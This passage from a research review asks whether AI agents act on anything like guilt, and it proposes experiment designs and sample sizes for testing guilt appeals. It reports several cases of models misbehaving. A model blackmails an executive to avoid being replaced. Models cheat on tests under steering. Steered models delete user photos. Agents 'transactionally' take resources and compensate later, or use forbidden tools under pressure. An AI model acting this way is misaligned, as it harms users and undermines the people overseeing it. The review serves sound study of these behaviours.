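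The guilt signal cut grid taps by about three quarters. With the record of past guilt, Qwen's average fell to roughly one tap per agent. The signal may have mostly prevented repeat taps, since an agent received it only after its first tap.

Mohammadi and Yavari write that the agents discovered apologies and gifts without explicit instruction, but the signal described the agent as wanting to put things right. An agent that then apologises may be following the prompt, or writing what a person described that way would do next. For Gemini, describing the feelings once at the start reduced tapping about as much as the changing signal did, and produced more gifts. For Qwen, the timing made a large difference to tapping, but a plain reminder of the rule after each tap might have worked just as well, which the experiment didn't test.

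Without the signals, both models tapped the grid more than 30 times per simulation and gave no power away. They had no way to return power to the hospitals, so this isn't good evidence that they lack anything like guilt. Agents that received the guilt signal gave power to each other, whereas guilty people in Cryder and colleagues' experiments favoured their own victims.

Some agents that read about guilt in the opening prompt took it into account in their plans. They decided to tap the grid for power and make up for it afterwards, a strategy Mohammadi and Yavari call "transactional morality".

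### Emotion patterns inside models

As a model reads and writes, its internal activity at each step is a long list of numbers. Interpretability researchers can compare the activity for texts about one emotion with the activity for other texts to find a direction in those numbers associated with that emotion. They can then add that direction to the model's activity as it runs, which they call steering, and see whether the model acts differently.

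In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and extracted a direction in the model's activations for each emotion. They tested some of these directions in a fictional scenario where the model, working as an office email assistant, learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" direction raised that rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. The released version rarely resorts to blackmail in this test.

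Steering the model towards desperation also made it cheat more on programming tasks it could not solve honestly, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm. Similarly, an apology in an agent's reply doesn't show that anything like guilt produced the repair.

In one programming task, activity along the "desperate" direction rose with each failure and fell when a cheating solution passed the tests. A representation that only tracked how badly the task was going would rise and fall in the same way, so the drop may only look like relief.

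The same direction was also active when other people were desperate, such as when the executive pleaded with a colleague to keep quiet. Researchers testing the stranger's email would have to distinguish the agent's representation of the stranger's distress from anything like distress in the agent itself.

Anthropic found that these directions come from pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, and that later training changes when they become active. This supports the imitation explanation but doesn't rule out appeasement, since a model could learn the pattern from human text and then learn in assistant training to apply it to upset users. The directions also mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current passage, not a lasting mood. A mistake Maria's agent made last week might therefore have no effect on it unless the mistake came up again in the text it was processing.

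*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, a 2026 critique, disputes how closely such patterns resemble emotions. It grants that they affect Claude's output, but finds no sign that they reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals and people. The steering experiments in Anthropic's summary show that an emotion-like pattern can change what a model does, but none of them used guilt, so they don't show that a guilt pattern can do the same.

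### Accusations, pain and relief

In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) came closer to studying guilt by extracting a direction for pain from 25 open models. Their examples of pain included humiliation and being forced to act against one's values. The direction made words such as "guilt", "shame", "hurt" and "worthless" more likely.

The direction was more active than average when a user mistreated the model (by 0.43 standard deviations) or accused it of moral failure (0.48), and less active than average when the user was suffering (0.60). Directions for fear and negative emotion were, on average, more active for the user's suffering. Models therefore seem to represent an accusation differently from a description of someone's misery, which they would have to do to respond differently to blame and pity. The direction was about as clear in models without assistant training, which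 again suggests that it comes from human text.

Tagliabue and colleagues then steered a version of Qwen 2.5 32B that they had trained not to deny having feelings, and made it choose between two buttons. The table shows how often it chose the first button.

| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
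| Delete the user's photos or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Carry out a harmful request or decline | 9% | 41% | 34% | 58% | 60% |
| Agree with a false claim or correct it | 0% | 11% | 15% | 13% | 3% |

The steered model deleted photos the user loved and hardly ever agreed with a false claim, so a goal of pleasing the user does not explain its behavior. It carried out more harmful requests, but steering with a random direction produced most of the same increase. When the researchers asked which button was better to press and which was worse, it named the harmful one both times on 52% of prompts. Steering seems to have disrupted its avoidance of harm without giving it a new goal.

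Pain steering also did not make the model seek relief. When offered a button that promised to relieve its pain with no downside, the model pressed it 56% of the time with steering and 86% without. The effects also depended on keeping the steering strength within a narrow range. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first.

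*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) reports something closer to relief-seeking. The experimenters steered the open model OLMo-2-32B in a generally negative direction and gave it a tool that removed the steering. The model used the tool on about 35% of turns, compared with about 7% when steered in random directions and 4% to 5% in positive ones. Tagliabue and colleagues found no such effect with their pain direction, even on OLMo-2-32B, so not every negative state makes a model try to escape it. A guilt direction would need its own test, ideally one that measures whether the model repairs the harm, since switching off the state does nothing for the person harmed.

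Steering also adds a pattern artificially, and ordinary messages may not activate that pattern strongly enough to change what the model does. Tagliabue and colleagues took 140 conversations in which a user had insulted, dismissed or manipulated the model and, without steering, offered it the button that deleted the user's photos. In 560 choices, the model never pressed it. A less extreme option might have given a different result, but high rates under steering don't predict how often an angry email would succeed.

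### Making amends when nobody complains

The clearest test of the three explanations would be to let an agent discover its own mistake. Suppose Maria's agent sent a customer's phone number to the whole mailing list last week, and nobody has noticed. Today it comes across the message while looking for an invoice. If it tells Maria and drafts a request for the recipients to delete the number, appeasement can't be the reason, because nobody is upset. Consistency can't be the reason either, as long as the agent hasn't already apologised or promised to fix such mistakes.

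A careful agent might do all this because protecting customers is part of its job. So in half the trials, the record should show that Maria sent the message herself. An agent that was only being careful would do as much about her mistake as about its own. If something in the agent worked like guilt, the agent should do more when the mistake was its own, and perhaps take extra care with that customer's next order.

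A second comparison would add an angry email from the customer. If the agent made amends only after the email arrived, and did so equally often whether the mistake was its own or Maria's, appeasement would be the best explanation. To test consistency, the researchers could add an apology from the agent to only some of the conversations.

With an open model, researchers could also find a direction for guilt in the model's activations, using shame, sadness and fear as controls, and weaken that direction during the test. If the agent then repaired fewer of its own mistakes but just as many of Maria's, something in the model would be functioning like guilt.

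## Human and model effects on one scale, and the missing test of dose

Psychologists usually report the effect of guilt as a correlation or in standard deviations, while researchers who test models report percentages. Two standard formulas convert these results to one scale. On that scale, several effects on models are close to the average effect of a guilt message on people, but the experiments compared such different things that the match is largely a coincidence.

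### Two conversions

One formula turns an odds ratio into d, a difference in standard deviations:

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3/π

The formula treats each yes or no as the result of a hidden willingness to comply, with anyone above a certain threshold complying. It assumes that willingness follows a logistic curve, which looks much like a bell curve, and that an appeal shifts the whole curve without changing its width. A standard logistic curve has a standard deviation of π/√3, or about 1.81, so dividing the logarithm of the odds ratio by 1.81 gives the shift in standard deviations.

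The other formula starts from a correlation:

d = 2r/√(1 − r²)

It assumes two groups of equal size and no hidden scale, and it treats yes-or-no answers as ones and zeros. The small-sample correction in Hedges' g hardly matters here.

The formulas can give different effect sizes for the same data. If compliance rises from 20% to 30%, the correlation formula gives 0.23 and the odds ratio formula gives 0.30. If it rises from 1% to 11%, they give 0.43 and 1.38. For an action that an agent rarely takes, the choice of formula can triple the apparent effect.

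### The effects side by side

The table uses the odds ratio for results in percentages and the correlation for the review by Boster and colleagues. The human average for door-in-the-face comes from a review by O'Keefe and Hale that Jordan cites.

| Who faced what | Published result | d or g | Relation to guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, guilt messages, all outcomes (Peng and colleagues) | g = 0.19 | 0.19 | Guilt itself |
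| People, guilt messages, behaviour only (Peng and colleagues) | g = 0.16 | 0.16 | Guilt itself |
| People, a wrong and then a request (Boster and colleagues) | r = .26 | 0.54 | Guilt is the presumed cause |
| People, door-in-the-face, average (Jordan) | Odds ratio 1.46 | 0.21 | Guilt is one possible cause |
| Chat models, larger favour against smaller (Meincke and colleagues) | 24% to 31% | 0.19 | Obligation |
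| Chat models, all seven pressures (Meincke and colleagues) | 35.3% to 51.3% | 0.36 | General pressure |
| Airline agents, emotional appeal (Nakash and colleagues) | 42.5% to 50.0% | 0.17 | Guilt mixed with other emotions |
| A small agent, reminder of an agreement (Boots) | 43.3% to 96.7% | 2.0 | Obligation |

Some of these figures are much more precise than others. The 95% interval for the effect of guilt messages on people is 0.10 to 0.28. For the airline agents, it is about −0.18 to 0.51, even if every run counts as independent.

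The conversions add some uncertainty. A correlation of .26 corresponds to a rise from 20% to about 44%, and the odds ratio for that rise gives 0.63 rather than 0.54. The figure for all seven pressures also depends on the order of the arithmetic. Averaging the percentages before converting gives 0.36, while converting each pressure before averaging gives 0.41.

### When the measure changes the verdict

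Door-in-the-face worked slightly better on Claude Opus 5 than on the students in the 1975 experiment when measured in percentage points, but slightly worse when measured by odds ratio.

| Who faced door-in-the-face | Asked directly | After the larger request | Rise in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students in 1975 | 16.7% | 50.0% | 33.3 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 65.8% | 36.5 | 4.6 |
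| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 32.3% | 25.8 | 6.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 17.3% | 13.7 | 5.4 |

Opus 4.8 gained less than half as many points as the students, but its odds ratio is higher than theirs. Among these three models, Opus 5 has the largest gain in points and the smallest odds ratio.

Both measures are valid. Maria would care about the change in percentage points, because that is how many more times in a hundred she would lose her spreadsheet. An odds ratio is more useful for predicting the same appeal's effect at a different baseline, provided the appeal shifts willingness by a constant amount.

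The choice of human study matters more than the choice of measure. The 1975 result is unusually strong, while the average odds ratio across human studies is 1.46. An effect of that size would have raised Opus 5's rate from 29.3% to about 38%, well below the 65.8% that Jordan observed.

### Why equal numbers are not equal effects

The effect of guilt messages on people and the effect of the larger favour on chat models are both 0.19. However, the human studies compared guilt with a neutral message, while the chat experiment compared one favour with another. The human figure also covers attitudes and felt guilt, whereas the model figure covers only written answers.

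Changing the control can reverse the sign of the effect. When the control is a bare request instead of a smaller favour, the larger favour has an effect of −0.37 on chat models, although the prompts also differ in wording.

The choice of requests matters as well. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven chat models to judge 240 short moral stories, then had a user push back with a single line. The control omitted only that line. They also asked each model the same question about each story many times to measure how divided its answers were. A mildly worded opposing opinion changed the verdict about 40 percentage points more often on stories where a model's answers were divided than on stories where it always gave the same answer.

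A researcher can therefore get a large or a small average from the same model by choosing different requests. Meincke and colleagues deliberately chose borderline requests. Experiments on people didn't select requests this way, which may explain part of any gap between people and models.

### Rankings that do not hold

Comparing ranks instead of effect sizes avoids the conversions but doesn't solve the problem. Unity ranked second in the chat experiment but last in the web test by Korgul and colleagues, while reciprocity rose from joint last to third.

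Part of this reversal arises because the web ranking uses final success rates, while the chat ranking uses the rise over a control. When both rankings use final rates, unity comes fourth and reciprocity sixth in the chat study, and commitment and social proof take the top two places in both studies. The correlation between the two rankings then rises from about 0.2 to about 0.6, though with only seven principles, chance could easily produce either figure.

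The web ranking also combines models that differed widely. Reciprocity succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and authority against DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 accounted for 273 of the 948 successes and GPT-5 for only 80, so the combined ranking mostly reflects the more susceptible models. Each principle appeared in only five texts, and different texts might have changed the order.

Jordan reaches a similar conclusion about techniques. Door-in-the-face had a much smaller effect than foot-in-the-door on GPT-5 mini, but on Opus 5 it added about as much as the strongest of the seven pressures did on other models. In an earlier study that Jordan cites, researchers condensed door-in-the-face into a single message, with no real refusal, and it ranked near the bottom of forty techniques.

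The order of models from most to least easily moved also depends on the kind of pressure. Huang and Zhang used one set of lines in which the user stated the opposite opinion and another in which the user only challenged the answer. Within each set, the models kept nearly the same order from line to line (correlations of 0.82 and 0.88), but between the sets the correlation was −0.01. GPT-5 mini moved 38 points when the user stated a fairly confident opinion and 5 when the user mildly challenged it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 13 and 22 points. A model that resists one kind of social pressure may give way easily to another, so its response to flattery or authority is not a sound basis for predicting its response to guilt.

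### Strength, repetition and escalation

Stronger guilt appeals do not reliably increase people's compliance. Testing whether the same is true of AI agents would require varying the strength of the appeal while keeping the request fixed. No such test for guilt seems to have been published yet, though several recent studies include parts of one.

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) has the design closest to a test of dose. In one experiment, an agent can change a customer's email address, send a verification code or pass the case to a human, and company policy allows the change only after valid verification. The user applies one type of pressure at rising strength until the agent acts or the messages run out, and a control conversation contains no pressure. Stronger messages therefore always come later, so the design cannot separate the effect of strength from the effect of timing. Part of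 the other experiment avoids this problem by testing each of three strengths in a separate single-turn conversation, but the agent there only answers questions.

Stopping at the first concession also makes it hard to tell whether stronger messages work better. Suppose 100 agents receive a mild message and 30 concede. A moderate message then moves 20 of the remaining 70, and a strong one moves 10 of the remaining 50. The success rate falls from 30% to 29% to 20%, but only agents that had already resisted twice received the strong message. The running total rises from 30 to 50 to 60, but it can never fall, and it might have risen just as far if the user had repeated the mild message.

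Repetition is still worth testing, since a real stranger may refuse to give up, and it can show whether an agent becomes more likely to give in over time. But it cannot replace varying the strength of the appeal, because every repeat also lengthens the conversation and gives the agent another chance to make a mistake. Escalating demands, like those Alex made of Ash, are an even worse substitute, because the request changes along with the pressure.

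*Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) shows how to separate the effect of repetition from that of emotion. In it, a user pushes a chat model three times in fixed words, either plainly or with one extra sentence at the start of each push. In twelve conditions, that sentence contains an emotional appeal or a faulty argument. Subtracting the plain result from the emotional one leaves the effect of the added sentence. The same method would work for guilt appeals and for agents with tools.

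*Under Pressure* (2026) keeps the programming task fixed and varies the emotional tone of a follow-up message to small models across eight versions, one of which uses shame. The versions differ in the kind of emotion but not the amount. They also give the model different information. One adds permission to the pressure by telling the model that a shortcut is acceptable.

When researchers varied the strength of the pressure, its effect often did not rise steadily. Huang and Zhang presented opposing opinions at three levels of confidence, and the more confident ones were not consistently more effective. Of their challenges, insults moved models least. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied eight kinds of pressure, each at a low or high level, to agents that could use a forbidden tool. Of 336 comparisons, 228 showed no change, 50 showed more use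 of the tool at high pressure and 58 showed less. But each comparison had at most six runs per pressure level, so the smallest change it could register was about 17 percentage points.

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) gives an example of why testing two levels is not enough. Its simulated purchasing assistants had to buy from certified suppliers, which cost much more than the others. With a firmly worded rule and no mention of a fine, Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When the prompt mentioned a small fine and an unlikely audit, compliance fell to 34%. With a large fine and a likely audit, it returned to 100%. An experimenter who compared only no fine with a large one would have concluded that fines made no difference. The effect of guilt appeals could also dip or peak at intermediate strengths.

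They also tried nine kinds of pressure from employees, none of them guilt. Urgency was by far the most effective, and under a mildly worded rule with a small fine, it cut compliance to 9% or less on all twelve models. We would therefore learn little about guilt from a guilt message that also mentions a deadline.

### The missing experiment

Maria's bakery could be one scenario among many. The agent would work on copies of her mailbox and files, and someone would ask it to delete the spreadsheet. The delete tool would only log the attempt, as the forbidden tool did in Qi and colleagues' test.

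The request would stay the same in every version, while the message around it would vary:

| Feature | Versions | Question it would answer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Neutral, mild, moderate, strong | Does compliance rise steadily, level off or fall? |
| Blame | The message blames the agent, or only describes suffering | Does blame weaken the appeal, as it seems to in people? |
| Amends | The message presents the action as a repair, or simply asks for it | Does a way to make amends help? |
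| Fault | The agent's records contain the mistake, or show that it never happened | Does a real wrong work better than an invented one? |
| Speaker | Maria or a stranger | Does the agent weigh guilt by who has authority? |

The neutral message should be as long as the guilt messages and arrive at the same point in the conversation. A second control with only the bare request would show whether any extra text changes the agent's behaviour. Jordan found that one harmless question before the request was enough to change it.

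To measure the strength of a guilt appeal in a way that other researchers can reuse, an experimenter could have people rate how guilty each message tries to make its reader feel, then sort the messages into levels by those ratings. Each level should include several wordings so that the result doesn't depend on one sentence. Giving the same messages to people who do the agent's job would provide the missing human comparison.

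Varying the speaker fairly is harder. Maria has the right to delete her own files, so an agent that obeys her has done nothing wrong. To fix this, Maria could say at the start that any deletion needs her accountant's approval. The test would then be whether guilt makes the agent skip that approval, which would be required whether Maria or the stranger asked.

The agent should also have a working way to ask for help. Qi and colleagues found that, in 18 of 21 combinations of model and scenario, agents used the forbidden tool more often when the authorised one failed permanently than when it failed temporarily. An agent that cannot reach Maria may delete the file because it has run out of alternatives. The log should therefore record whether the agent asked Maria, made a reasonable repair or abandoned its other work, as well as whether it tried to delete the file.

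### How many scenarios it would take

The usual formula for comparing two percentages gives the number needed in each group:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the compliance rates without and with the appeal. The constant 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. By the odds ratio conversion, an effect of 0.19 would raise compliance from 35% to 43.2%, and detecting that would take about 550 independent scenarios per group. From a baseline of 5%, the same effect would raise compliance only to 6.9%, and detecting it would take about 2,400 per group.

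| Effect to detect | Scenarios per group from 35% | Scenarios per group from 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 (people who have done wrong) | 65 | 230 |
| 0.19 (guilt messages, all outcomes) | 550 | 2,400 |
| 0.16 (guilt messages, behaviour) | 790 | 3,500 |
| 0.10 (low end of the interval for guilt messages) | 2,000 | 9,300 |

The second column depends heavily on how you interpret the human figure. If 0.19 is a standardized difference in compliance scored as 0 or 1, compliance would rise from 5% to about 10%, and roughly 430 scenarios per group would be enough. The experimenter should choose an interpretation before collecting data.

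Blame might be easier to study than the appeal itself. Peng and colleagues found an effect of 0.36 for appeals without blame and 0.08 for appeals with it. If agents showed the same gap, about 250 scenarios of each kind would be enough to detect it, assuming a 35% baseline. Detecting a gap half the size of the main effect would take more than 2,000.

Repeated runs of one scenario cannot replace new scenarios, because they tend to turn out the same way. Based on the rates that Nakash and colleagues published for plain requests to airline agents, when one run of a task led to a forbidden action, another run of the same task did so about 75% of the time, compared with about 19% when the first run did not. The correlation between runs of the same task is about 0.56, so the 80 runs (four for each of 20 tasks) give about as much information as 30 independent runs. More repeats of the same 20 tasks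 could never raise that number above about 36.

Large totals can hide the same problem. The 18,000 conversations that Meincke and colleagues ran for each pressure cover only six requests.

Using each scenario in both groups reduces the number of scenarios needed. The experimenter can start two fresh copies of an agent on the same scenario, send one the guilt message and the other the neutral message, and compare the results. The size of the reduction depends on how much the effect varies between scenarios. On Opus 5, the effect of door-in-the-face had a standard deviation of 31 points across questions. If guilt varied as much, detecting the rise from 35% to 43.2% would take about 300 scenarios with one run of each version, about 135 with ten, and about 115 even with unlimited runs.

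Those scenarios would also have to differ in more than their setting. Changing the bakery to a flower shop would add little if the message, file and request stayed the same. Jordan began with 116 candidate questions and had 60 left after removing near-duplicates, and those 60 covered only 35 kinds of institution.
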